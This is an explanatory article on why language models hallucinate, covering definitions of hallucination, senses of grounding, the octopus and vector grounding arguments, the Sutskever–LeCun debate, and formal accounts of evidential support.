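# Grounding and Feedback in Language Models: Does Contact with the World or Continual Fine-Tuning Reduce Hallucination?

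## What hallucination, grounding and feedback mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, coding assistants and many search tools run on these models. Their output is fluent and often correct, but it sometimes includes a made-up date or a citation to an article that doesn't exist, in the same tone as the correct sentences around it. Researchers call such statements hallucinations.

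One long-standing explanation for hallucination is that models learn mostly from text. On this view, a system trained on the word "museum" only alongside other words has no connection to actual museums, so it is unsurprising when its sentences about them are wrong. The proposed remedy is contact with something beyond a fixed body of text. Such contact could come from a robot body, errors from running a program, objections from users, or training that continues for as long as the model is in use. Developers have tried all of these. Judging the results requires care because "hallucination", "grounding" and "feedback" each have several meanings, and an argument that holds for one meaning can fail for another.

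### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is text, split into whole words or parts of words (tokens), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers that determine how input turns into output are the model's parameters, or weights. A small model has millions of them, and the largest have more than a trillion. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them.

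Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The developer gathers web pages, books, computer code and other writing, often trillions of tokens in all, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the quantity that this stage maximises:

L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

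Here U is the text, uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens used in the prediction, and Θ is the set of weights. Training adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable.

Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If most pages that mention a museum give its closing time as five o'clock, and the museum has since moved it to six, pretraining favours "five". Truth affects training indirectly, to the extent that people write true things and that predicting their writing well depends on the facts. During pretraining, the model always continues from the real text, even after a bad prediction. In use, the program picks a token, adds it to the input and predicts again, so a wrong closing time becomes part of the text the model continues.

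Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions. If asked about opening hours, it may well respond with another question, since questions on web pages often come in lists. Fine-tuning makes the base model more useful by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. According to van Duijn and colleagues, fine-tuning for a new task typically takes minutes to hours, while pretraining a large commercial model may take months.

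Reinforcement learning usually comes after that, and it doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. The model produces outputs, each output receives a score (the reward), and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and those predictions serve as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each output by checking, for example, whether code compiles or whether the solution to an equation is right. The reward may be as simple as plus one or minus one. Someone comparing two answers about a museum's opening hours may not have looked up the hours, in which case their preference rewards how the answer is presented, whether or not it is correct. A program with the museum's timetable would reward the correct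 hours.

### False statements and unfaithful ones

Broadly, a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by anything available to the model. Many studies use narrower definitions, which are inconsistent with each other.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the disagreement through several fields. In machine translation research, a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used the word for any passage that the original document did not support, even if the passage happened to be true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to cover factual errors as well. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes factuality hallucination, a conflict with known facts about the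 world, from faithfulness hallucination, a departure from the input or context.

An answer can have either fault without the other. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge questions would mark it as correct. Both judgments are reasonable, because the question doesn't specify whether the user wants the address given in the passage or a real one in London.

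Definitions also differ on whether outdated answers are hallucinations. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, counts as hallucination only output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. Its example is a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which, in late 2024, names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong, since Paris hosted the 2024 games, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* classes it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. On the broad definition it is a hallucination, because it is false. The narrow definition is useful to developers, because a model that misreports its training data needs a different fix from one whose data are out of date. The broad definition suits users who only need a correct answer.

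The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" cause extra confusion. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, and this usage is fairly stable. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019. The meaning of "extrinsic" varies more. In older work, it describes content that the source document neither confirms nor contradicts, while Bang and colleagues use it for content inconsistent with the training data.

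Researchers also disagree about whether claims that nobody can check are hallucinations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, count all unverifiable content as hallucination, but acknowledge that others would exempt some of it, such as an idea for a research paper. They also count cases where a model contradicts its own earlier output. For example, an answer about the head of the NBA begins with the current commissioner, Silver, and ends with his predecessor, Stern.

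Liu and colleagues offer a way to put all this in order. Every test of hallucination, they argue, assumes a reference world (W), which settles what is true, a view, which is the part of that world open to the model, and a policy (P) for conflicts between sources. Let x be the input, y the output, and C(y) the set of separate claims in the output. A truth function T assigns each claim c the value true, false or unknown, and

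y hallucinates if and only if some c in C(y) has T_{W,P}(x, c) = false.

For a summary, the reference world is the document. For a general question, it is the world at large. Liu and colleagues do not count an unknown claim as a hallucination, so they disagree with Zhang and colleagues, and their definition is narrower than the broad one. Under their definition, even a long answer counts as a hallucination if it contains one false claim. Applying the definition also requires keeping hedges intact, because "the museum opens at ten" and "the museum probably opens at ten" are different claims, and a test that treats them as the same will misjudge a cautious model.

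Liu and colleagues ask what it would mean to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". We can't interpret that figure without knowing the reference world and the policy for conflicts.

### Words tied to things, statements tied to evidence

"Grounding" is used even more loosely. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, identify five senses of the term and rightly complain that writers often conflate them.

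Two senses of grounding matter most for hallucination. Grounding in the world is a connection between a model's words or internal states and the things they are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this referential grounding. For example, the word "Paris" refers to the city, and arguably so does a map of it. Philosophers have long disputed whether a system that learns from text alone can have such a connection. Grounding in evidence is support for a particular statement from a source, an observation or a test result. The closest of their five kinds of grounding is epistemic grounding, the link between language and information in a store of knowledge. Their example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that searched a collection of medical rules and facts to suggest diagnoses of blood infections.

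Grounding in the world is a property of a system's words and internal states, while grounding in evidence is a property of each statement it makes. A system can therefore have one kind of grounding without the other.

Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot when the local museum opens on Tuesday. The chatbot's model has learned only from text, and suppose the sceptics are right that its word "museum" connects to nothing in the world. A search tool adds the museum's own web page to the input, the page lists ten o'clock, and the model answers "ten o'clock". Even so, the answer is very well grounded in evidence, because the visitor can trace it to the page. If the page is out of date, its error will make the answer false, but the answer will still be faithful to its source.

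Suppose a robot that guides visitors around the same building is asked the same question. It has cameras and wheels, has crossed the entrance hall several thousand times, and reliably connects the word "museum" with this museum. If any machine is grounded in the world, this one is. But it works only on weekend afternoons, has never recorded a sign with the weekday hours, and has no timetable. Its language model produces "nine o'clock" because museums often open at nine. The answer is about the right building, but the robot has no evidence of this museum's weekday hours. If the museum does open at nine, the answer is true by luck. It still counts as a hallucination on the broad definition, although a test that only compares answers with a key would pass it.

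Sensorimotor grounding links a word to representations of sights, sounds and movements inside the same system, and relational grounding links words to other words, as "bachelor" is linked to "unmarried". Communicative grounding, unlike the other senses, involves two speakers. When people talk, they check that each has understood the other, which builds what the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called common ground. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, point out that researchers on language technology use "grounding" for almost any link between text and data, while cognitive scientists mean this process of reaching a shared understanding. They call it static grounding when a system looks up an answer and takes the common ground for granted, and dynamic grounding when the two sides establish it through questions and confirmations. If the town has two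 museums, a chatbot using dynamic grounding would ask which one the visitor means. Without asking, it may give fully documented hours for the wrong museum.

### Feedback in the text and feedback in the weights

Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong hours and the visitor types back that the museum is closed on Mondays. What has the model learned?

A visitor's correction does not ordinarily change the model's weights. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language model as a function without memory, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. It keeps nothing between calls. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software around the model puts earlier messages back into each new prompt. The next prompt therefore includes the correction, and the next answer may well be right. Researchers call such adaptation in-context learning when the prompt supplies examples or instructions.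 It can be very effective, but it doesn't change the weights, so another visitor who asks the same question the next morning starts from the same model.

Alternatively, the developer can collect corrections and train on them. This changes the weights, so the corrections reach every user of the updated model and nobody has to supply them again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists the main drawbacks: training takes computation, new learning can damage old knowledge and skills (forgetting), and a lesson spread across the weights is hard to find, date or delete. Repeated updates can also make a passing remark or the model's own mistake permanent, so a visitor's mistake about Mondays does more harm in the weights than in a single conversation.

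An external memory, a store of notes outside the model, lies between these. Tablan and Taylor (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, pair a model whose weights stay fixed with a store of short, plain-language rules, which their system distils from successes, failures and corrections. When a similar task comes up, the system retrieves the relevant rules and adds them to the prompt. The model still receives feedback as text, but the text now persists after the conversation ends. Developers can inspect these notes and remove a bad one, which is an advantage over weights. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that a growing store fills with stale and conflicting entries, and that a useful note is effectively lost once the search no longer ranks it highly. The method in *Cortex* (2026) instead takes material that already helps a model when it is in the prompt and writes the benefit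 into new weights, so that the benefit remains after the text is removed.

How feedback is used is separate from where it comes from. An error message from a failed program can go into the prompt, where the model may use it to repair that program. It can also become a low reward in reinforcement learning, which can change how the model answers later questions, including those that will never produce an error message.

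### Improvement over time, and its price

Answering questions does not change a model's weights, so a released model does not learn from use unless its maker updates it or gives it a memory. The claim that models will hallucinate less "over time" can therefore mean three things. The first is that a model hallucinates less within a conversation as corrections and search results accumulate in the prompt. The second is that it hallucinates less across weight updates, as its developer keeps training it on new data or on users' reactions. Continual learning aims to do this without losing the model's earlier abilities. The third is that this year's model makes fewer false statements than last year's. The new release may differ from the old one in its pretraining data, size, fine-tuning and tools all at once, so a lower error rate alone is not enough to tell which change caused it.

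A model can also make fewer false statements by answering fewer questions. Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Abstention is often the right response, and the robot guide would have done better to abstain on Tuesday's hours. But as Bang and colleagues observe, abstention prevents hallucinated content without adding any knowledge, whereas a retrieved document can supply the missing fact. A chatbot that answered every question about the museum with "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would not help visitors. Zhang and colleagues list unhelpful evasion as a separate fault, alongside bias and ambiguity.

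A reported drop in errors after some form of contact with the world is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which signal reached the model, how that signal made false statements rarer, and how many correct answers the model withheld as a result.

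## The octopus thought experiment: can meaning be learned from text alone?

The argument that text alone cannot connect words to things is older than large language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) applied it to programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Such a program might link the symbol DOG to the symbols PET and FURRY, but only a person could interpret them as being about dogs. Harnad asked how meaning could belong to the system itself and not just to the people who interpret it.

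He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every unknown word is defined by other unknown words. The philosopher John Searle had made a related point in 1980 with his Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. The answers may be fluent, but Searle held that nothing in the room understands them.

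Dictionaries do teach people words, because readers already know many of the words in the definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a mathematical network of words and definitions to work out how many words a reader must learn some other way in order to learn the rest from the dictionary. Harnad thought this other way was through the senses. He proposed that symbols should rest on traces of what reaches the sense organs and on innate or learned detectors for the features that distinguish a category.

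### The octopus on the telegraph line

Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied the same reasoning to language models. In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands. Each finds a telegraph, and they chat over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It also notices that some words turn up in similar contexts. But it has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out from a row of objects.

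The octopus then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it could not build the device. But B used to answer similar-looking messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A assumes that someone meant those words. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus cannot give useful advice. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it generated the response, "You're not going to get away with this!"

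Behind the story is an argument that depends on two definitions. By form, Bender and Koller mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Bender and Koller separate this from an expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across its uses. "It's cold in here" conventionally describes the temperature, but the speaker may intend to get a window closed. Conventional meaning also leads outside language, because there must be some way to test it for truth against the world.

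With those definitions, the argument runs as follows.

1. A language model's training data consist only of form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information for a learner to recover that relation.
4. Therefore, a system trained only as a language model cannot learn meaning.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and more text would not change it, since more text is only more form. Bender and Koller add two plainer cases. In the first, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never on what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to run one. In the second, a model is trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call both tests ridiculous because it is unfair to expect a model to pass when its training data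 lack the information it needs.

They also cite findings that infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from television or radio, and that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. These are good reasons to think that children need other people to learn a language, but they are weaker evidence about machines. A model trains on far more language than any child could hear, and the argument depends on what information the text contains, not on how a child extracts it.

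### Are the training data only form?

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict strings. For example, they exempt a model that later trains on reading comprehension exercises, because the exercises specify how the meaning of one piece of text relates to that of another.

Computer code is a harder case for Bender and Koller's argument. Public Java code includes unit tests, which check a program's output against an expected output, so the training text pairs some programs with results. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these pairs, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. That condition looks too strong, because a model predicting the next token of a test file already has to predict the expected output, and it will do so more accurately if it has learned what the program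 does.

Few of today's chatbots are trained only to predict text. Developers also fine-tune them on people's judgements of their answers, reward them for code that runs, and often train them on images. The thought experiment's premise therefore roughly fits a base model from 2020, but not most current products. The argument still matters as a claim about pretraining, where models learn most of their vocabulary.

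### Does meaning depend on reference?

Other critics deny that words get their meaning mainly from the things they refer to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that people understand "justice", which has no visible referent, and "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine can exist. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used them without knowing they named the same object.

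Their best example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of glass, too small to see, or larger than a house for very large packages. People would still call them stamps, as long as someone paid for them and attached them to letters to have the letters delivered. Nobody learned the word by considering all of those objects. Its connection to payment, letters and delivery seems to fix its meaning. Philosophers call a concept's place in such a network its conceptual role. Similarly, the equation F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration to each other, and people can use it without being able to say what mass ultimately is.

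Text contains a lot of information about such connections. A model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered has part of the conceptual role of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that the model has the whole role. They treat reference as one optional part of a conceptual role, important for some words and irrelevant for others. On this view, meaning comes in degrees. The octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", including what a coconut looks like, just as people who used the word "water" before anyone knew about H₂O lacked part of its meaning.

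Words without referents, such as "perpetual motion machine", are a weaker objection to Bender and Koller than Piantadosi and Hill suppose. Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent, and they explicitly allow intents about bank accounts, computer files and purely imaginary worlds. The stamp example is harder for them, because there the relations between concepts seem to determine which objects the word applies to. Their reply is that relations among expressions are a kind of "deep syntax", and that equating them with meaning ignores the main purpose of language, which is to convey what people intend. Both sides agree that the octopus would not recognise a coconut, and it is hard to say how much of their dispute is about the world and how much is about the word "meaning".

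### Reference borrowed from other speakers

People often refer to things they have never encountered. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still refer to it. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained such cases by a word's history. Some people have direct dealings with a thing and name it, others learn the name from them, and later speakers refer to the same thing because their use of the word goes back to the people who named it. These later speakers can refer to the thing even if they can't identify it or are badly wrong about it.

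Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argue that even if a model receives only strings of text, those strings have histories that connect them to the world, and this may be enough for the model's own words to refer. The word "Paris" in a chatbot's answer would then refer to Paris for much the same reason that it does when used by someone who has never visited France. If that is right, Bender and Koller's description of the training data as mere form is misleading, because the data are words that people have already used to talk about things.

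It is hard to say who or what can borrow reference. A photocopier also reproduces words with a history, but it does not refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the two cases by novelty: a copier's output carries the meaning of its human author, whereas a model produces sentences that nobody has written before. This explains why the question arises for models and not for copiers, but it does not show that models can refer. A person who borrows a name normally intends to use it as other people do, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. Borrowing reference would also not make a model accurate, because a model that can refer to uranium in this way does so in its false sentences as much as in its true ones.

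### What a learner can recover from text

The claim that form contains too little information is partly about what models will be able to write and partly about what their writing means. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus's messages would eventually diverge from those of a speaker who knew about coconuts. People constantly find new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

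The octopus thought experiment has failed as a prediction about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current models often give plausible answers to questions about building coconut catapults. A superintelligent octopus ought to do even better. Bender and Koller wrongly treated memorisation as the only alternative to meaning. A model has too few weights to store every possible exchange, and it predicts new text more accurately if it has learned the regularities that produced its training text.

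Piantadosi and Hill compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. The inference is possible because gravity caused the movements, and human concepts similarly shaped the text people wrote. They also cite work on dynamical systems showing that measurements of a single variable over time can sometimes reveal the geometry of a system with many dimensions. Neither analogy proves that text contains enough information to recover meaning, but they show that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could work out from limited data.

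The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick draws a similar lesson in *Symbols and Grounding in Large Language Models* (2023). She argues that it is too early to rule models out on principle and that researchers should investigate what the models have learned. Colour is a convenient place to start because text contains words for colours but not the colours themselves. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 experiment by Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained on text recovered key features of the geometry of colour space.

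Roma Patel and Pavlick took this further in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They prompted models with a few colour words, each paired with numerical codes for amounts of red, green and blue light, and then asked about other colour words. In another task, they used a grid of typed characters to show a model what "left" meant, and tested whether it could then apply "right". The smaller models, versions of GPT-2, struggled. The largest, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, learned the words in the examples and extended the pattern to several it had not been shown.

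Colour codes are common on the web, so a model might simply remember them. To test this, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colour space, which changes every code but preserves the relations between colours. A model that had only memorised the usual codes would fail there, but one that had learned how the colours relate could work out the new codes from the examples. GPT-3 did better in rotated spaces than in scrambled ones, where the relations no longer held. GPT-3 is an early model by current standards, and the result is best read as showing what text prediction could already achieve in 2022.

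In a later study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people rate about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some ratings measure qualities such as how pleasant a word is, while others measure how strongly people experience the thing it names through sight or smell, or through actions of the hand or foot. Models matched people best on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less well on sensory features, and worst on motor features. Models that were also trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision.

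The pattern suggests that text leaves out some of what people know from having bodies, or at least makes it hard to learn. The comparison with image-trained models supports this, although these models can differ from text-only ones in other ways.

Neither study settles whether a model's words refer to anything. Someone who has only a table of the distances between every pair of towns in a country can draw an accurate map, but cannot tell which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. Knowing the positions of a few towns would answer both questions. Patel and Pavlick's examples gave GPT-3 similar fixed points, and their results suggest that a model trained on text may need only a few. These points play the same role as a small starting vocabulary in the dictionary problem. But the "world" in their experiment was also text, in the form of numbers and typed grids. Matching "cyan" to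 three numbers does not show that the word, inside the model, is about a colour. A poor match on sensory ratings does not show that reference is missing either, since a person blind since birth can refer to the moon.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a language model's internal states could be about anything in the world, such as uranium, when the model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and only ever relates one vector to another. They call this the vector grounding problem. They claim only that some of a model's internal states can be about things in the world, not that models understand language or have minds. They support this claim with two conditions taken from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things.

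One condition for a state to represent something is that it carries information about that thing. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, and text carries information about the world because people who live in the world write it. Even word order can reflect events, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order they happened. This condition cannot be sufficient, because every effect carries information about its cause, and almost everything would then represent something.

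The state must also have the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this idea of function from biology. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept animals with hearts alive. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution favoured neurons that did so. Unlike smoke, a state with a function can be wrong. Those neurons are wrong when they respond to an edge that is not there, as they do in some optical illusions. On this account, an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and evolution or learning preserved the state for that reason.

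The second condition is harder for a language model to meet, because pretraining rewards matching the text rather than the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore give most weight to training on human feedback. If the judges always prefer the more truthful of two answers, training will favour internal states that help the model produce true answers. Whether those states succeed then depends on how the world is, so they have acquired the function of tracking it.

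Real judges do not always check the facts, and may reward presentation instead. Coelho Mollo and Millière sensibly restrict their claim to areas where factual accuracy was an explicit criterion. A model could therefore be grounded on subjects that judges checked carefully and not on others, with no visible difference in its writing.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that base models are already impressive before any human feedback, so it would be odd if a comparatively small adjustment like fine-tuning gave their outputs meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's abilities are separate from its grounding. Very simple organisms have internal states that are about things, and a very capable system might have none.

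They also suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Researchers found that its internal states recorded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held an opponent's. When they altered those states so that an opponent's piece counted as the player's own, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using this record to predict moves. But Othello has strict rules and a small, fixed set of pieces and squares. General text has neither, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that pretraining probably produces such grounding only in limited areas.

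Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that grounding depends on a model's history. On their account, if an untrained model's weights happened to match those of a trained chatbot, its internal states would not be about anything. It would still produce the same answers as the chatbot, with the same mistakes. Grounding in their sense therefore cannot, on its own, make a model more accurate, although the training that creates it may.

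The account also explains why Coelho Mollo and Millière think images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They are unnecessary because a text-only model can meet both conditions with the right training. They are insufficient because linking words to sensory representations, as Harnad proposed, only links one representation to another, and the sensory one still needs its own connection to the world. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, succeeds whenever it pairs them correctly, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states any function beyond the matching. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot to carry out, but the language model was not trained on whether those steps worked, so connecting it to the robot did not make its words any more grounded.

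Training on the results of actions is a different case. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which training favours internal states because they help the system act successfully. They also say that a model's internal states might be about features of the world that people have no concepts for.

### Solved, or only avoided?

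Researchers still disagree about these arguments. In a 2022 survey of 480 language technology researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. In their 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues still describe the field as deeply divided. In philosophy, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) goes well beyond Coelho Mollo and Millière, arguing that models ground the meanings of words and genuinely understand language. By contrast, Harnad still holds in *Language Writ Large* (2024) that ChatGPT lacks the direct sensory and bodily grounding that would connect its words to their referents. He attributes much of its surprising success to regularities in language itself that become available at very large scale.

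Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects to specifying conditions for grounding at all, because any list of conditions is a description in language, and a description of grounding is not itself grounding. This is true but seems to prove too much, since a description of digestion does not digest anything, yet we can still use it to identify correctly which animals are digesting. A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post raises a more troubling objection for them. Engineers also select the internal states of a simple automatic controller because they guide successful behaviour, so why would those states not qualify as grounded? Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that they do, since they already allow for meaning in very simple systems, but then being grounded in the world would distinguish a language model from very little else.

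A more formal objection comes from Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, who argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the connections between them, to compare two ways of answering a question. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or can prompt a model and interpret its output. Let h stand for the person's situation, including what they already know and want to find out. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally competent person could draw from the reliable texts, and P_AI(h) is the set that a reader would take from the model's output. The model avoids hallucination in that situation if

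P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that everything in the model's answer is also something the person could have learned from the texts. Any proposition outside that set is a hallucination.

This standard requires an answer to be supported, not necessarily true, so a chatbot that repeats an out-of-date museum page meets it, and a robot guide that guesses the right hours does not. When a question is ambiguous because two visitors type the same words but mean different museums, the safe answer contains only what is true of both museums according to the texts. Formally, it is the intersection of the sets P_human(h) for every situation that could have produced the prompt.

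People also experience the world directly, which Floridi and colleagues represent by an arrow from a person's situation to the possible states of the world. The model's route has no such arrow. It relies on text that people have already connected to things, which is why they say it circumvents the problem. The mathematics does not prove this, because they left the arrow out when they set up the diagram. Coelho Mollo and Millière would accept that a text-only model is linked to the world only through people, but they disagree with Floridi and colleagues about whether such indirect links give the model's words a meaning of their own.

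Floridi and colleagues also conclude that hallucination is intrinsic to how language models work. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because a lack of direct access to the world explains why a text-only model depends on what people have written, but not why it would contradict that writing.

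## Does missing grounding explain false statements? The 2023 dispute between Sutskever and LeCun

In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun disagreed publicly about whether language models hallucinate because they lack contact with the world. The journalist Craig Smith reported their views in *Hallucinations could blunt ChatGPT's success*, an article for IEEE Spectrum. Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, was confident that hallucination would disappear with time and expected reinforcement learning from human feedback to eliminate it. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought that feedback would not be enough and that the design of language models had to change, according to a summary in the newsletter Turing Post. When LeCun (2023) shared Smith's article, he asked whether AI systems must be "grounded in reality, not merely learn from language", and answered yes.

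### What each man thought was missing

HackerNoon published Smith's full interview with Sutskever. Smith had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it had credited him with awards he never won. He suggested that language models have no understanding of the reality behind their words. Sutskever disagreed, saying that predicting text well requires learning about whatever produced it, so pretrained models "already know everything they need to know about the underlying reality". He pointed out that they place purple closer to blue than to red after learning from text alone. He thought images would make such learning faster but were not necessary.

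Sutskever argued that models make things up because pretraining teaches them about the world but not how to give good answers. He thought people's reactions could teach them that, and saw "quite a high chance" that this would deal with hallucinations completely. He said "let's find out" about whether a model would really learn this.

LeCun set out his case at more length in a 2024 podcast, quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. He compared the text a large model trains on, about 10¹³ tokens or roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes, with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, about 10¹⁵ bytes have reached the visual cortex, some fifty times the model's training data. *Highlights* also cites an estimate of the nerve's capacity that is ten times lower, which would reduce the ratio to about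 five. Bytes are also a poor measure of knowledge, since a second of looking at a wall adds little to the second before it. LeCun argued more broadly that people learn most of what they know by watching and acting, and that language leaves much of it out. He allowed that a simulated environment might do instead of a physical body.

But when Fridman asked why models hallucinate, LeCun gave an explanation that does not involve grounding. A model produces one token at a time, and each token has some chance of taking it outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is always e and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens stays reasonable with probability

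(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of error, a 1,000-token answer would stay reasonable only about 37% of the time. LeCun called independence a very strong assumption. It is too strong, because a later sentence can correct an earlier one, and a date is much more likely to be wrong than the word "the". The same calculation would apply to a robot that generated its answers one token at a time, even if it had learned from camera recordings.

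He also blamed the enormous variety of possible questions. Developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, he said, but they can never cover the rest.

LeCun has kept to his position. Brown University (2026) reported a talk in which he called for world models, systems that predict the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. In *AI for the Real World*, an interview with Gamble, he still held that systems trained to predict sequences of tokens do not understand the world. Sutskever has become more critical of current models. Notes on a December 2024 talk, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, record him agreeing that models that reason before answering might correct their own hallucinations. By November 2025, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he was complaining that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This criticism is about how models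 learn and does not commit him to LeCun's view that they need to learn from something other than text.

### The premise between grounding and truth

Suppose LeCun is right that models trained on text have no grounding in the world. It does not yet follow that they will say false things. The argument needs another premise: *a system without grounding in the world cannot keep its statements true.*

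The octopus argument does not establish this premise, because it is about what a model's words mean, and a sentence can be reliably true even if the machine that produced it doesn't understand it. The museum chatbot that copies the opening hours from the museum's page is a counterexample to the premise. A defender could instead use a weaker premise, that such a system cannot keep its statements true unless something outside it supplies the facts. This is much more plausible, but it applies to people too, since someone who has lived in a town for years still has to look up when the museum opens.

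Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, makes the most careful attempt to say what goes wrong in a system that learns only from text. Let R(ℓ) be the state of the world that a sentence ℓ describes. Let V₀ be a function that assigns 1 to every state that actually holds and 0 to every other, so that ℓ is true when V₀(R(ℓ)) = 1. No speaker has V₀ itself. A speaker has evidence, which gives an estimate of it, V̂₀. The evidence set is

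Ê = { ℓ : V̂₀(R(ℓ)) = 1 }

This set, Ê, contains every sentence that the evidence verifies and every paraphrase of those sentences. Two sentences are paraphrases if they would be true in exactly the same circumstances. A model has evidential closure if everything it outputs belongs to Ê. Bouyamourn calls such a model faithful, and also factual if its evidence is correct.

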